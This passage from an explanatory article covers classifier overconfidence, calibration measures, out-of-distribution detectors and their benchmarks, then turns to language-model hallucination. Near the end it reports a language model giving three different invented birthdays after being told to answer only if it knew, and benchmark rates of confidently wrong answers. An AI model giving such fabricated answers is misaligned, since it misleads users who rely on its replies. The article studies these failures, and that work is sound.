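For realistic pictures, the measurements in the same paper are more useful than the theorem. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 91 per cent of its own test pictures, with an average confidence of 94.9 per cent. The lowest possible confidence was 10 per cent. None of the network's possible answers was correct for photographs of house numbers, yet its average confidence on them was 80.0 per cent. The average was 76.4 per cent on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object and 82.5 per cent on random noise.

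So the confidence does fall, but whether it falls far enough to be useful depends on how different the new pictures are. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold that lets through 95 per cent of the familiar pictures and sends the rest to a person. For the CIFAR-10 network, 78 per cent of the house numbers would also get through. For the digit network, a threshold set in the same way would let through only 12 per cent of pictures of clothing, but 37 per cent of handwritten letters. CVPR Daily, the newsletter of the computer-vision conference where Hein presented the work in 2019, concluded that a classifier's confidence "cannot be used for triggering human intervention". That fits the house numbers but is too strong in general, because the threshold would send most of the clothing pictures to a person.

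Hein and colleagues also tried adding noise pictures during training as a remedy. They searched near each noise picture for the version that gave the highest confidence, then penalised the network for any confidence on it. This barely affected accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers dropped from 80.0 to 26.3 per cent, but on the hundred other kinds of object it stayed at 76.4 per cent. The remedy helped with pictures that look very different from the training pictures, but not with new objects in similar-looking photographs.

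More recently, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed simplifying the network. In *Simplification Is All You Need Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, they attribute overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs to needless complexity, which they reduce by training a smaller network to imitate a larger one and by removing some of the ReLUs. Each step reduced overconfidence, and the combination did better in their tests than the leading methods they compared it with. It also improved detectors built to flag unfamiliar pictures.

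This can't remove the effect in the theorem, because a network with no ReLUs at all is a single region that goes on forever, and its confidence still approaches 100 per cent far away. The benefit has to come at ordinary distances, where real pictures are. One plausible guess is that a simpler network has smoother boundaries and so produces fewer large score gaps by accident.

### Corruption in measured steps

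When a picture is damaged but still has a correct label, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A network that is always 80 per cent confident and right half the time has an ECE of 30 percentage points.

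ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates errors from correct answers. On the first 100 questions in the earlier two-model example, Model A had an ECE of zero even though its confidence gave no warning of errors, while Model B, whose confidence identified every error, had an ECE of about 19 points.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared plain softmax confidence with several methods meant to improve it, and later studies usually start from this comparison. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also used rotated digits, newsgroup posts, records of ad clicks and bacterial DNA.

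*Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. An engineer picks the T that best fits a set of familiar pictures with known labels. With T = 2, a gap of 5 between two scores becomes 2.5, and confidence falls from 99.3 per cent to 92.4 per cent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated, and that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. Temperature scaling never changes which class wins. With two classes, it also keeps the pictures in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. It can't undo the ReLU effect, because dividing by 2 only doubles the distance at which the tiny network reaches 99.3 per cent.

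The other main methods average several predictions. *Dropout* runs one network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. An *ensemble* consists of separate networks, ten in this study, that start training from different random settings. The predictions usually agree on familiar pictures but can differ on strange ones. If one network assigns 99 per cent confidence to "cat" and another assigns 99 per cent to "dog", their average is about 50 per cent for each.

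The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE, in percentage points, across the distorted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

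Ovadia and colleagues found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling did well on mild distortions but fell behind on severe ones, because a temperature fitted to clean pictures doesn't suit badly damaged ones. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Ensembles were the most reliable, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Giving a single network twice as many filters did not help, so the advantage doesn't come simply from size. However, an ensemble of five needs five times the computing and memory of a single network.

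The study separately tested inputs with no correct label, and the results were poor. Most methods gave high confidence to pictures that weren't digits when the network had been trained only on digits. In the DNA test, a classifier trained on ten kinds of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, again the ensemble, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right.

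### Newer networks that start out underconfident

The networks in that study are now old. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest designs of the time, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across the picture), were among the best calibrated and lost less of their calibration under distribution shift. Size and the amount of pretraining (earlier training on a larger collection) did not fully explain this, and they concluded that the network's design mattered a great deal.

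*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested heavily pretrained networks published in 2022 and 2023 and found that they were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older transformer was right 81.8 per cent of the time with an ECE of 3.8. So greater accuracy came with worse calibration, contrary to the 2021 finding.

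The order reversed on distorted images. The older networks' ECE rose with each step in intensity, as it had in 2019, while the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original method, the newer networks' ECE also fell, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and the older networks' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

Part of this improvement arises because ConvNeXt starts with low confidence, which its figures on clean pictures imply averages roughly 77 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy fog cuts its accuracy from 86 to 70 per cent and its confidence from 77 to 68. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, even though confidence still falls too little, by nine points when accuracy falls by 16. Hekler and colleagues explain the result in the same way, but they also found that changes in confidence matched changes in accuracy more closely in the newer networks than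 in the older ones, so some of the gain is real.

If a system calls a person whenever confidence falls below a threshold, an underconfident network will call one for more answers that were correct. Temperature scaling fixes this on clean pictures, and it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6. But for an underconfident network the fitted T is below 1, which raises every confidence, including those on damaged pictures that were already high enough. Scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 1.8 points at the fourth intensity and 3.4 points at the fifth.

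The pattern also didn't hold when Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and another newer network on photographs of skin lesions. The calibration error again rose with the classification error. They think the robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the design, while the 2021 study put more weight on design. The skin-lesion result favours pretraining, because the design was the same in both cases, but Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train networks that differ in one respect at a time. They also found that convolutional networks were the better calibrated networks on all four of their medical datasets.

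*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) still describes "dangerous overconfidence on shifted data" as the usual outcome. Its training method cut one measure of calibration error by 40 per cent on slides of tissue. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked how overconfidence develops in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, calibration error was lowest after about 60 passes through the training data and then rose until training ended at 200, while accuracy improved only slightly. Pictures that had received low confidence at pass 60 ended up with nearly as much confidence as the rest. Further training had thus removed a form of doubt that the network showed partway through. The fully trained network had an ECE of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. The same rise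 in calibration error appeared in a transformer and in a language model.

The evidence is less clear for models that link pictures with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, which score each class by how similar the picture is to a written description of that class. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, so these models look severely underconfident, while an ordinary classifier becomes somewhat overconfident under shift. But *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of only 4.4 points for such a model without further training, with an accuracy of 74.3 per cent, across ten sets of pictures. The ECE ranged from 1.6 points on one collection of everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite images.

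The two findings probably differ because the similarity scores were scaled differently. These scores lie close together, so the best class might score 0.30 and the next 0.20. In a two-class choice, that gap of 0.1 gives a confidence of 52 per cent. If the software first divides the scores by a temperature of 0.01, the gap becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995 per cent. Whether such a model counts as over- or underconfident therefore depends heavily on the temperature, which an engineer can change without altering what the model has learned.

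### Corrections tested on real shifts

Most of these studies use artificially damaged pictures. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, or wildlife photographs from new places. Models that began as large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted pictures and whichever calibration correction was used.

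Temperature scaling also did better than its record suggests when Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the set used for fitting T, at a ratio of about one to ten. This made confidence on shifted pictures more accurate and worked at least as well as a method designed for the purpose. Presumably the textures, which have no right answer, push T upwards and lower the confidence of every prediction. That would also explain why calibration on familiar pictures often got worse.

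Ensembles of only three models improved calibration under shift in every setting, and ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results overall. The pretrained ensembles did better when each model was corrected before averaging and the textures were left out. The study scored its models by ECE and by a measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, so the results show that confidence matched accuracy better, but not how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

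Even ensembles may not become less certain where there is no training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial two-class data for which they knew the true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points, but none of the four neural-network methods, which included ensembles and dropout, consistently became less certain on points far from the training data. The experiment covered three small datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

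They also give a reason to expect trouble when examples are scarce. If a class has turned up once in one trial, the observed share is 100 per cent, and this is the estimate that is correct on average over many repetitions. Starting from the assumption that every possible frequency is equally likely gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, which is more cautious but no longer correct on average. The two estimates are practically the same with thousands of examples, but with few or none, the caution comes entirely from the starting assumption, which somebody has to build in because the data cannot supply it.

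## Detectors that flag unfamiliar pictures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each picture looks, whatever label the classifier gives it, and flags the picture if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors reuse numbers the classifier has already calculated, so an engineer can add one to a trained network without retraining it.

Setting the detector's threshold is difficult because engineers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar pictures that will turn up. They usually set it on familiar pictures instead, as in the house-number example in the last section. This fixes in advance the share of familiar pictures that the detector will wrongly flag, but not the share of unfamiliar ones that it will catch.

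### One dog picture and four kinds of score

Suppose we show a photograph of a dog to a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. It scores the photograph 1 for airplane, 5 for cat and 0 for truck. It scores a photograph of a cat 5, 9 and 4 for the same classes. The scores here are invented.

The simplest detector, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest softmax probability and raises an alarm when it is low:

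MSP(x) = max_k p_k

In both pictures, the score for "cat" is 4 points higher than the score for "airplane" and 5 higher than the score for "truck". Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the classifier is 97.6 per cent confident in "cat" both times, and no confidence threshold can separate the dog from the cat.

The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax throws away, namely how large the scores are overall:

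E(x) = −log(e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

The detector treats pictures with low energy as familiar. The cat has an energy of −9.02 and the dog −5.02, so a threshold of −7 flags only the dog. The advantage depends on familiar pictures having larger scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as common "after suitable training or calibration", but it is not guaranteed. A dog that scored 9 for "cat" would have the same energy as the cat and would not be flagged.

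Another family ignores the class scores and looks at the *features*, the list of numbers that the network calculates just before them. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and Σ, which describes how the features vary within a class. It then measures the distance from the new picture's features h to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

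Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. Cats average 2 on the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 on the second, with a standard deviation of 2. For each feature, the formula divides the picture's distance from the cat average by the standard deviation and squares the result. D² is the sum of the two squares. A kettle at (7, 6) is five standard deviations from the average on the first feature and exactly average on the second, so its D² is 25 and it is easy to catch. A dog at (3, 4) is one standard deviation from the average on each feature, so its D² is 1² + 1² = 2. Cats themselves have an average D² of 2, so by this measure the dog looks like an ordinary cat.

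This happens with real networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The network was about 95 per cent accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. (For a detector, AUROC measures how well it separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones.) Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Softmax and energy cannot recover the difference either, because the network computes its class scores from the same features.

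*Nearest-neighbour* detectors measure the distance to the k-th closest training picture instead of a class average, so they don't assume that each class forms a neat cloud. They do have to store the features of many training pictures and search them each time. NNGuide, a newer variant, combines the neighbours with a score S, usually the energy with its sign reversed:

NNGuide(x) = S(x) × (1/k) Σ_i S(x_i) cos(h, h_i)

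The sum runs over the k neighbours that contribute most, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of features point the same way. Suppose a kettle and a cat both have S = 9, and so do all their neighbours. If the cat's cosine with its neighbours is 0.9 and the kettle's is 0.2, the cat scores 9 × 8.1 = 72.9 and the kettle scores 9 × 1.8 = 16.2. The method therefore catches an overconfident answer about a picture unlike anything in the training set, but not one about a dog whose features point the same way as a cat's.

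The last family measures how far the networks in an ensemble disagree. If H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally, the usual formula is

I(x) = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of each network's H

Suppose one network gives 90 per cent to "cat" and 10 per cent to "truck", and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network alone has an entropy of 0.47, so I is 0.53. If both networks gave 50–50, perhaps because the photograph shows a cat sitting on a truck, I would be zero. The subtraction removes uncertainty caused by an ambiguous picture and leaves only the disagreement between the networks. But I is also zero if both networks give 97.6 per cent to "cat" for the picture of the dog. Both were trained on the same three classes,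 so neither was trained to recognise dogs.

### Easy and hard unfamiliar pictures

Researchers usually test detectors on two kinds of unfamiliar pictures, *near* and *far*. In *OpenOOD* (2022), an early attempt at a common benchmark, near pictures show new classes in a style similar to the training pictures, while far pictures also have an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near pictures include apples and bottles from CIFAR-100, and far pictures include handwritten digits and textures.

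In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of five that work on a classifier that is already trained. ASH changes the activations in one of the network's late layers before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
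| Highest softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method in this table is best on every test. The best method for pictures far from ImageNet is the worst for CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbour is best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain softmax on pictures close to ImageNet, where Mahalanobis does little better than chance.

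The gap between near and far pictures on ImageNet is weaker evidence than it seems that similar new classes are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the new pictures by how badly detectors did on them, so the harder group was bound to have lower scores. They could not sort by meaning because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied. On the CIFAR sets, where they sorted by content, the gap is only a few points for most detectors, and on CIFAR-100 it reverses for softmax, which scored 0.80 on near pictures and 0.78 on far ones. The cat-and-dog experiment is better evidence that similar classes are harder, because the cause is visible in the features.

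Changing how the classifier is trained can help. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised ASH from 0.78 to 0.82 on near ImageNet pictures, the best result of any combination. *Outlier exposure* trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for pictures from an extra collection of unrelated objects. On CIFAR-100 this gave 0.88 for near pictures, against 0.80 for plain softmax, but Zhang and colleagues attributed this gain to the similarity between the extra collection and one of the test sets. On far pictures it reached only 0.81, and several methods that used no extra pictures did better.

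### Rankings that change with the network

The ImageNet figures above come from a ResNet-50. When Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers instead, ASH and another leading method got much worse, while a modified Mahalanobis score improved. The transformers were about five points more accurate than the ResNet but no better overall for detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers designed most of the detectors around convolutional networks.

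Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026, first posted November 2025) examined this dependence more closely in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained a VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch on four datasets of small pictures, and adapted a large pretrained vision transformer to the same datasets. They also varied the training method, and some of the methods teach a network to produce its own confidence score or to abstain.

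They used AUGRC rather than AUROC as their main measure. For a system that rejects its least confident answers first, AUGRC plots the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong as the system accepts more answers, then takes the area under that curve, so lower is better. They then ranked the methods across many tests and grouped those whose ranks were statistically indistinguishable, which guards against declaring a winner based on a tiny difference.

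For ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures, scores based on the softmax probabilities came out on top with both networks. For unfamiliar pictures the two networks parted ways:

| Pictures | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, but misclassified | softmax-based scores | softmax-based scores |
| Near | energy, highest raw score, NNGuide | gradient size, reconstruction error |
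| Far | distance and boundary methods, including NNGuide | gradient size, reconstruction error |

Reconstruction error measures how much of a picture's features the main patterns in the training features leave unexplained. The gradient method measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if the network were pushed to give equal probability to every class.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how the features cluster. The VGG-13 mapped the training pictures of each class to a tight cluster, especially when it had many classes to learn, so distance from the clusters helped identify unfamiliar pictures. The pretrained transformer's clusters were looser. They conclude that the learned features matter more than the choice of scoring formula.

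Averaging 50 runs of one network with dropout also had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10's familiar pictures, dropout worsened the best AUGRC from 3.9 to 4.5. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of 10, it improved the best figure from 97.1 to 91.4. The study covers only small pictures and two networks, and the researchers caution that the results may not transfer to newer or larger networks. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide for an engineer using a different network, and a proper test needs the unfamiliar pictures that the engineer doesn't have.

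### Uncertainty that stops responding

The theorem by Hein and colleagues in the last section covered the confidence of a single ReLU network. Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* (2021) extended the argument to other measures of uncertainty, including those that use several networks.

They increase one feature of an input while holding the others fixed, until the input reaches its last region, as in the earlier proof. If every class score in that region depends on every feature, the scores head towards plus or minus infinity as the feature keeps growing. The softmax probabilities then settle at fixed values, and so does any uncertainty measure calculated from them, though not necessarily at a high level.

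Ensembles have the same problem, because once each network's probabilities stop changing, the disagreement between the networks stops changing too. It may level off at a high value if the networks settled on different classes, or at zero if they settled on the same one. The result therefore shows that an ensemble's disagreement can't be trusted to grow with distance, but not that ensembles always miss distant inputs.

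Energy, which Ulmer and Cinà do not treat, can do worse than the measures they do. In the tiny network from the last section, the energy falls from −0.97 at x = 10, the edge of the training data, to −10.0 at x = 200, so inputs look more familiar the further they are from the training data. A distance score would avoid this problem here, since 200 is far from every training example and 2,000 is further still.

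How much this matters depends on the kind of data. The theorem does not apply to photographs, again because pixel values are limited, and Ulmer and Cinà illustrate their result on synthetic points. Their example of a setting at risk is a hospital that predicts patients' complications. The theorem's conditions are much easier to meet in a table of measurements, where a value can be hundreds of times too large because somebody typed the wrong unit. For pictures, the more relevant evidence is the earlier finding by Ovadia and colleagues that ensembles held up best under heavy distortion.

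### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity at all

Li and colleagues raise a broader objection, that a classifier's probabilities and features don't show whether a picture came from a new distribution. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, so its probabilities reflect how unsure it is about which known label to give, and its features reflect what was useful for choosing between those labels. They conclude that better formulas and larger networks can't fully repair detectors that rely on these probabilities or features.

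To support this, they looked for familiar pictures that seem doubtful and unfamiliar ones that don't. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and confidence is low, though the pictures come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with new classes, the AUROC of the softmax-type scores was only about 0.6. In the other direction, pictures of striped textures got the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was no better than chance. Across 14 networks, with a threshold that let 95 per cent of familiar pictures through, softmax-type scores also let through more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones on average. (They call this figure FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the reverse, the share of familiar pictures flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent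 of unfamiliar ones, so the two can't be compared.)

The researchers also estimated how much of the failure no scoring formula could fix. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage a real detector never has. If even this "oracle" confused the two groups, the features lacked the information needed to separate them. On a difficult set of new classes, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data still fell more than 5 AUROC points short of a perfect score for this reason. Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection hurt with others.

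The usual remedies have the same weakness. Li and colleagues added an "other" class to a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes by more than 10 per cent. Disagreement between networks, another warning signal, should shrink as the training data grow, because more data leave less room for different answers. But a dog is just as unfamiliar to a cat-and-truck classifier that has seen a million cats. In an experiment with three classes, more training data made a disagreement-based method worse at detection, until it was hardly better than a single network.

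Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not give the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A detector that knows the familiar curve exactly flags any value far from 0, including −2, although almost no unfamiliar value is that low. Its AUROC is 0.86. A detector that flags only high values gets 0.92, the best possible, but designing it requires knowing that unfamiliar values tend to be higher.

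### Replies, and a mistake in one benchmark

The benchmark results are an obvious objection to Li and colleagues' argument, since an AUROC of 0.96 on very different pictures is useful however the detector achieves it. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their argument is strongest for new classes that resemble the known ones, where the benchmark results support it.

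Some of the apparent failures come from the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that a detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a collection of scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also among the detector's examples of what was familiar. The detector correctly accepted them, which lowered its score. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. He also cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some popular collections of "unfamiliar" pictures contained known classes.

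This helps the detectors less than it seems to. Balachandran devised a check for the error and applied it to 24 standard pairs of image collections. It flagged only one, which he attributes to the pair being naturally hard rather than to a mistake. In his corrected tests, a classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, while detectors without such examples consistently did worse. That agrees with Li and colleagues' oracle. The exact figures deserve some caution because the work is a preprint by an independent researcher, who withdraws one of his own earlier findings in it as a product of circular measurement.

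The gap suggests training detectors on unfamiliar examples wherever possible. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), such detectors tend to perform better but need complete and relevant labelled data. Collecting such data is feasible for a factory camera with a known list of faults, but much harder for a car, which may meet a different surprise each time.

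### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by how many wrong predictions it discards, rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar pictures, the goal assumed so far. A classifier may correctly recognise a dog drawn in an unfamiliar cartoon style, but it may also mistake a dog for a wolf in a photograph just like those it trained on. They found that comparing how well monitors detect unfamiliar pictures doesn't reveal which is best at catching errors.

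*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts their definition and points out that even the training set usually contains pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to systems that use cameras to help land aircraft.

A classifier can make many errors on familiar pictures. The ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD tests got 23.8 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong, and a perfect OOD detector would flag none of these errors because it flags only unfamiliar pictures.

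Detecting unfamiliar classes and warning of wrong answers also conflict when a picture of a known class has been blurred or redrawn. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their ImageNet test that counted such pictures as familiar, because a person would still see a dog in a blurry photograph of one. Most detectors lost more than 10 per cent of their AUROC on near pictures, and softmax fell from 0.76 to 0.61, because the detectors tended to flag the altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues treat those flags as mistakes. But the classifier labelled only 54 per cent of the combined familiar and altered pictures correctly, so many of the flags may have marked wrong answers that a user would want to know about.

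Li and colleagues advise choosing between coping with blurry pictures and catching new classes. For blurry pictures, engineers should make the classifier robust rather than train it to be unsure. For pictures of new classes, every answer the classifier gives is wrong, so detecting unfamiliar pictures also detects errors. A deployed system will meet both kinds of picture, along with ordinary mistakes, and nobody sorts them in advance. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore argues for evaluating a system on the mixture, which current measures largely fail to do. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best scores for detecting mistakes on familiar classes were often not the best for detecting new classes, so a single score may not be enough.

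### When unfamiliar pictures are rare

AUROC also does not account for how often unfamiliar pictures turn up. Suppose a system receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. A person checking them would look at about 53 familiar pictures for each unfamiliar one.

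A threshold that misses fewer unfamiliar pictures wastes more checks on familiar ones. The table assumes that the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar and one for unfamiliar pictures, placed to match the example.

| Familiar pictures flagged | Unfamiliar pictures caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 99 | about 16,750 | 0.6% |
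| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

The engineer has to let 42 of the 100 unfamiliar pictures through for just over a third of the alarms to be real. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a picture and the staff time available, which AUROC does not measure.

This hypothetical detector, with an AUROC of 0.99 under the same assumption, is also better than the real ones. The softmax-type scores that Li and colleagues tested missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures on average when they flagged 5 per cent of familiar ones. At that rate, there would be fewer than 40 correct alarms alongside the 4,995 false ones, or under 0.8 per cent of all alarms.

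Some of the false alarms may still be useful. If the classifier is 95 per cent accurate on familiar pictures, it makes 4,995 mistakes on them. A detector based on softmax flags the pictures with the lowest confidence, which the classifier gets wrong more often than the rest. Suppose 2,000 of the detector's 4,995 false alarms fall on misclassified pictures. Then 2,095 of the 5,090 alarms, or 41 per cent, point to a wrong answer. The detector could therefore be fairly useful for finding errors, even though fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are for unfamiliar pictures.

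A larger share of alarms are real when unfamiliar pictures become common, for instance because a camera has moved to a new site. If 10,000 of 100,000 pictures are unfamiliar, the original detector catches 9,500 of them and raises 4,500 false alarms, so 68 per cent of its alarms are real. The total number of alarms rises from about 5,000 to 14,000, so an engineer could tell from the daily count alone that something had changed. The engineer could retrain the classifier or switch it off, but by then the system would have processed thousands of unfamiliar pictures, and the warning would come too late for the first people who relied on its answers.

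## Language models asked about things they do not know

A large language model trains on so much of the internet that most questions resemble something in its training text. A request for someone's birthday is worded like many others there, though the date itself may be missing. A detector that scores how unusual an input looks, as some detectors for images do, would therefore have little evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

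For a language model, distribution shift is largely a matter of missing facts. An obscure fact may appear only once in the training text, and a recent one may not appear at all. A fact that is common in English may be rare in a language with little text online. The user may also ask about an invented name, or ask a question that has no answer because it rests on a false premise. In each case the useful reply is some form of "I don't know", but a model can just as easily produce a fluent answer.

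In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

### How often current models answer wrongly

*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) measures how often models guess, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets none for declining to answer, and its net score can range from −100 to 100. At the launch in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By September 2026, the top score was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

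Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from a model's accuracy gives the percentage it got wrong. Fable 5.1 had 68 per cent accuracy and a net score of 46, which implies that it was wrong on 22 per cent of the questions. The table applies this calculation to rounded figures and adds the results that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

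| Model | Test version | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | original | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

When Fable 5.1 doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three and otherwise doesn't attempt one. Carbon gives a wrong answer in about one such case in nine. Of the answers the models attempt, about 76 per cent of Fable's and 93 per cent of Carbon's are right.

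Artificial Analysis calls the first of these figures the *hallucination rate*. It is the share of unsuccessful replies that are wrong answers, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. A model can also get a low rate by refusing nearly every question. In September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but it is a tiny model that can't store many of the answers, so it must have declined almost every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, 4 per cent, but its net score isn't among the top three, which means that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

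### Questions where every available answer is wrong

A model's rate of declining to answer is only useful as a warning if it rises when the model lacks the answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested this on eight models with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with another wrong answer in its place. A model that picks any option in the second version is wrong.

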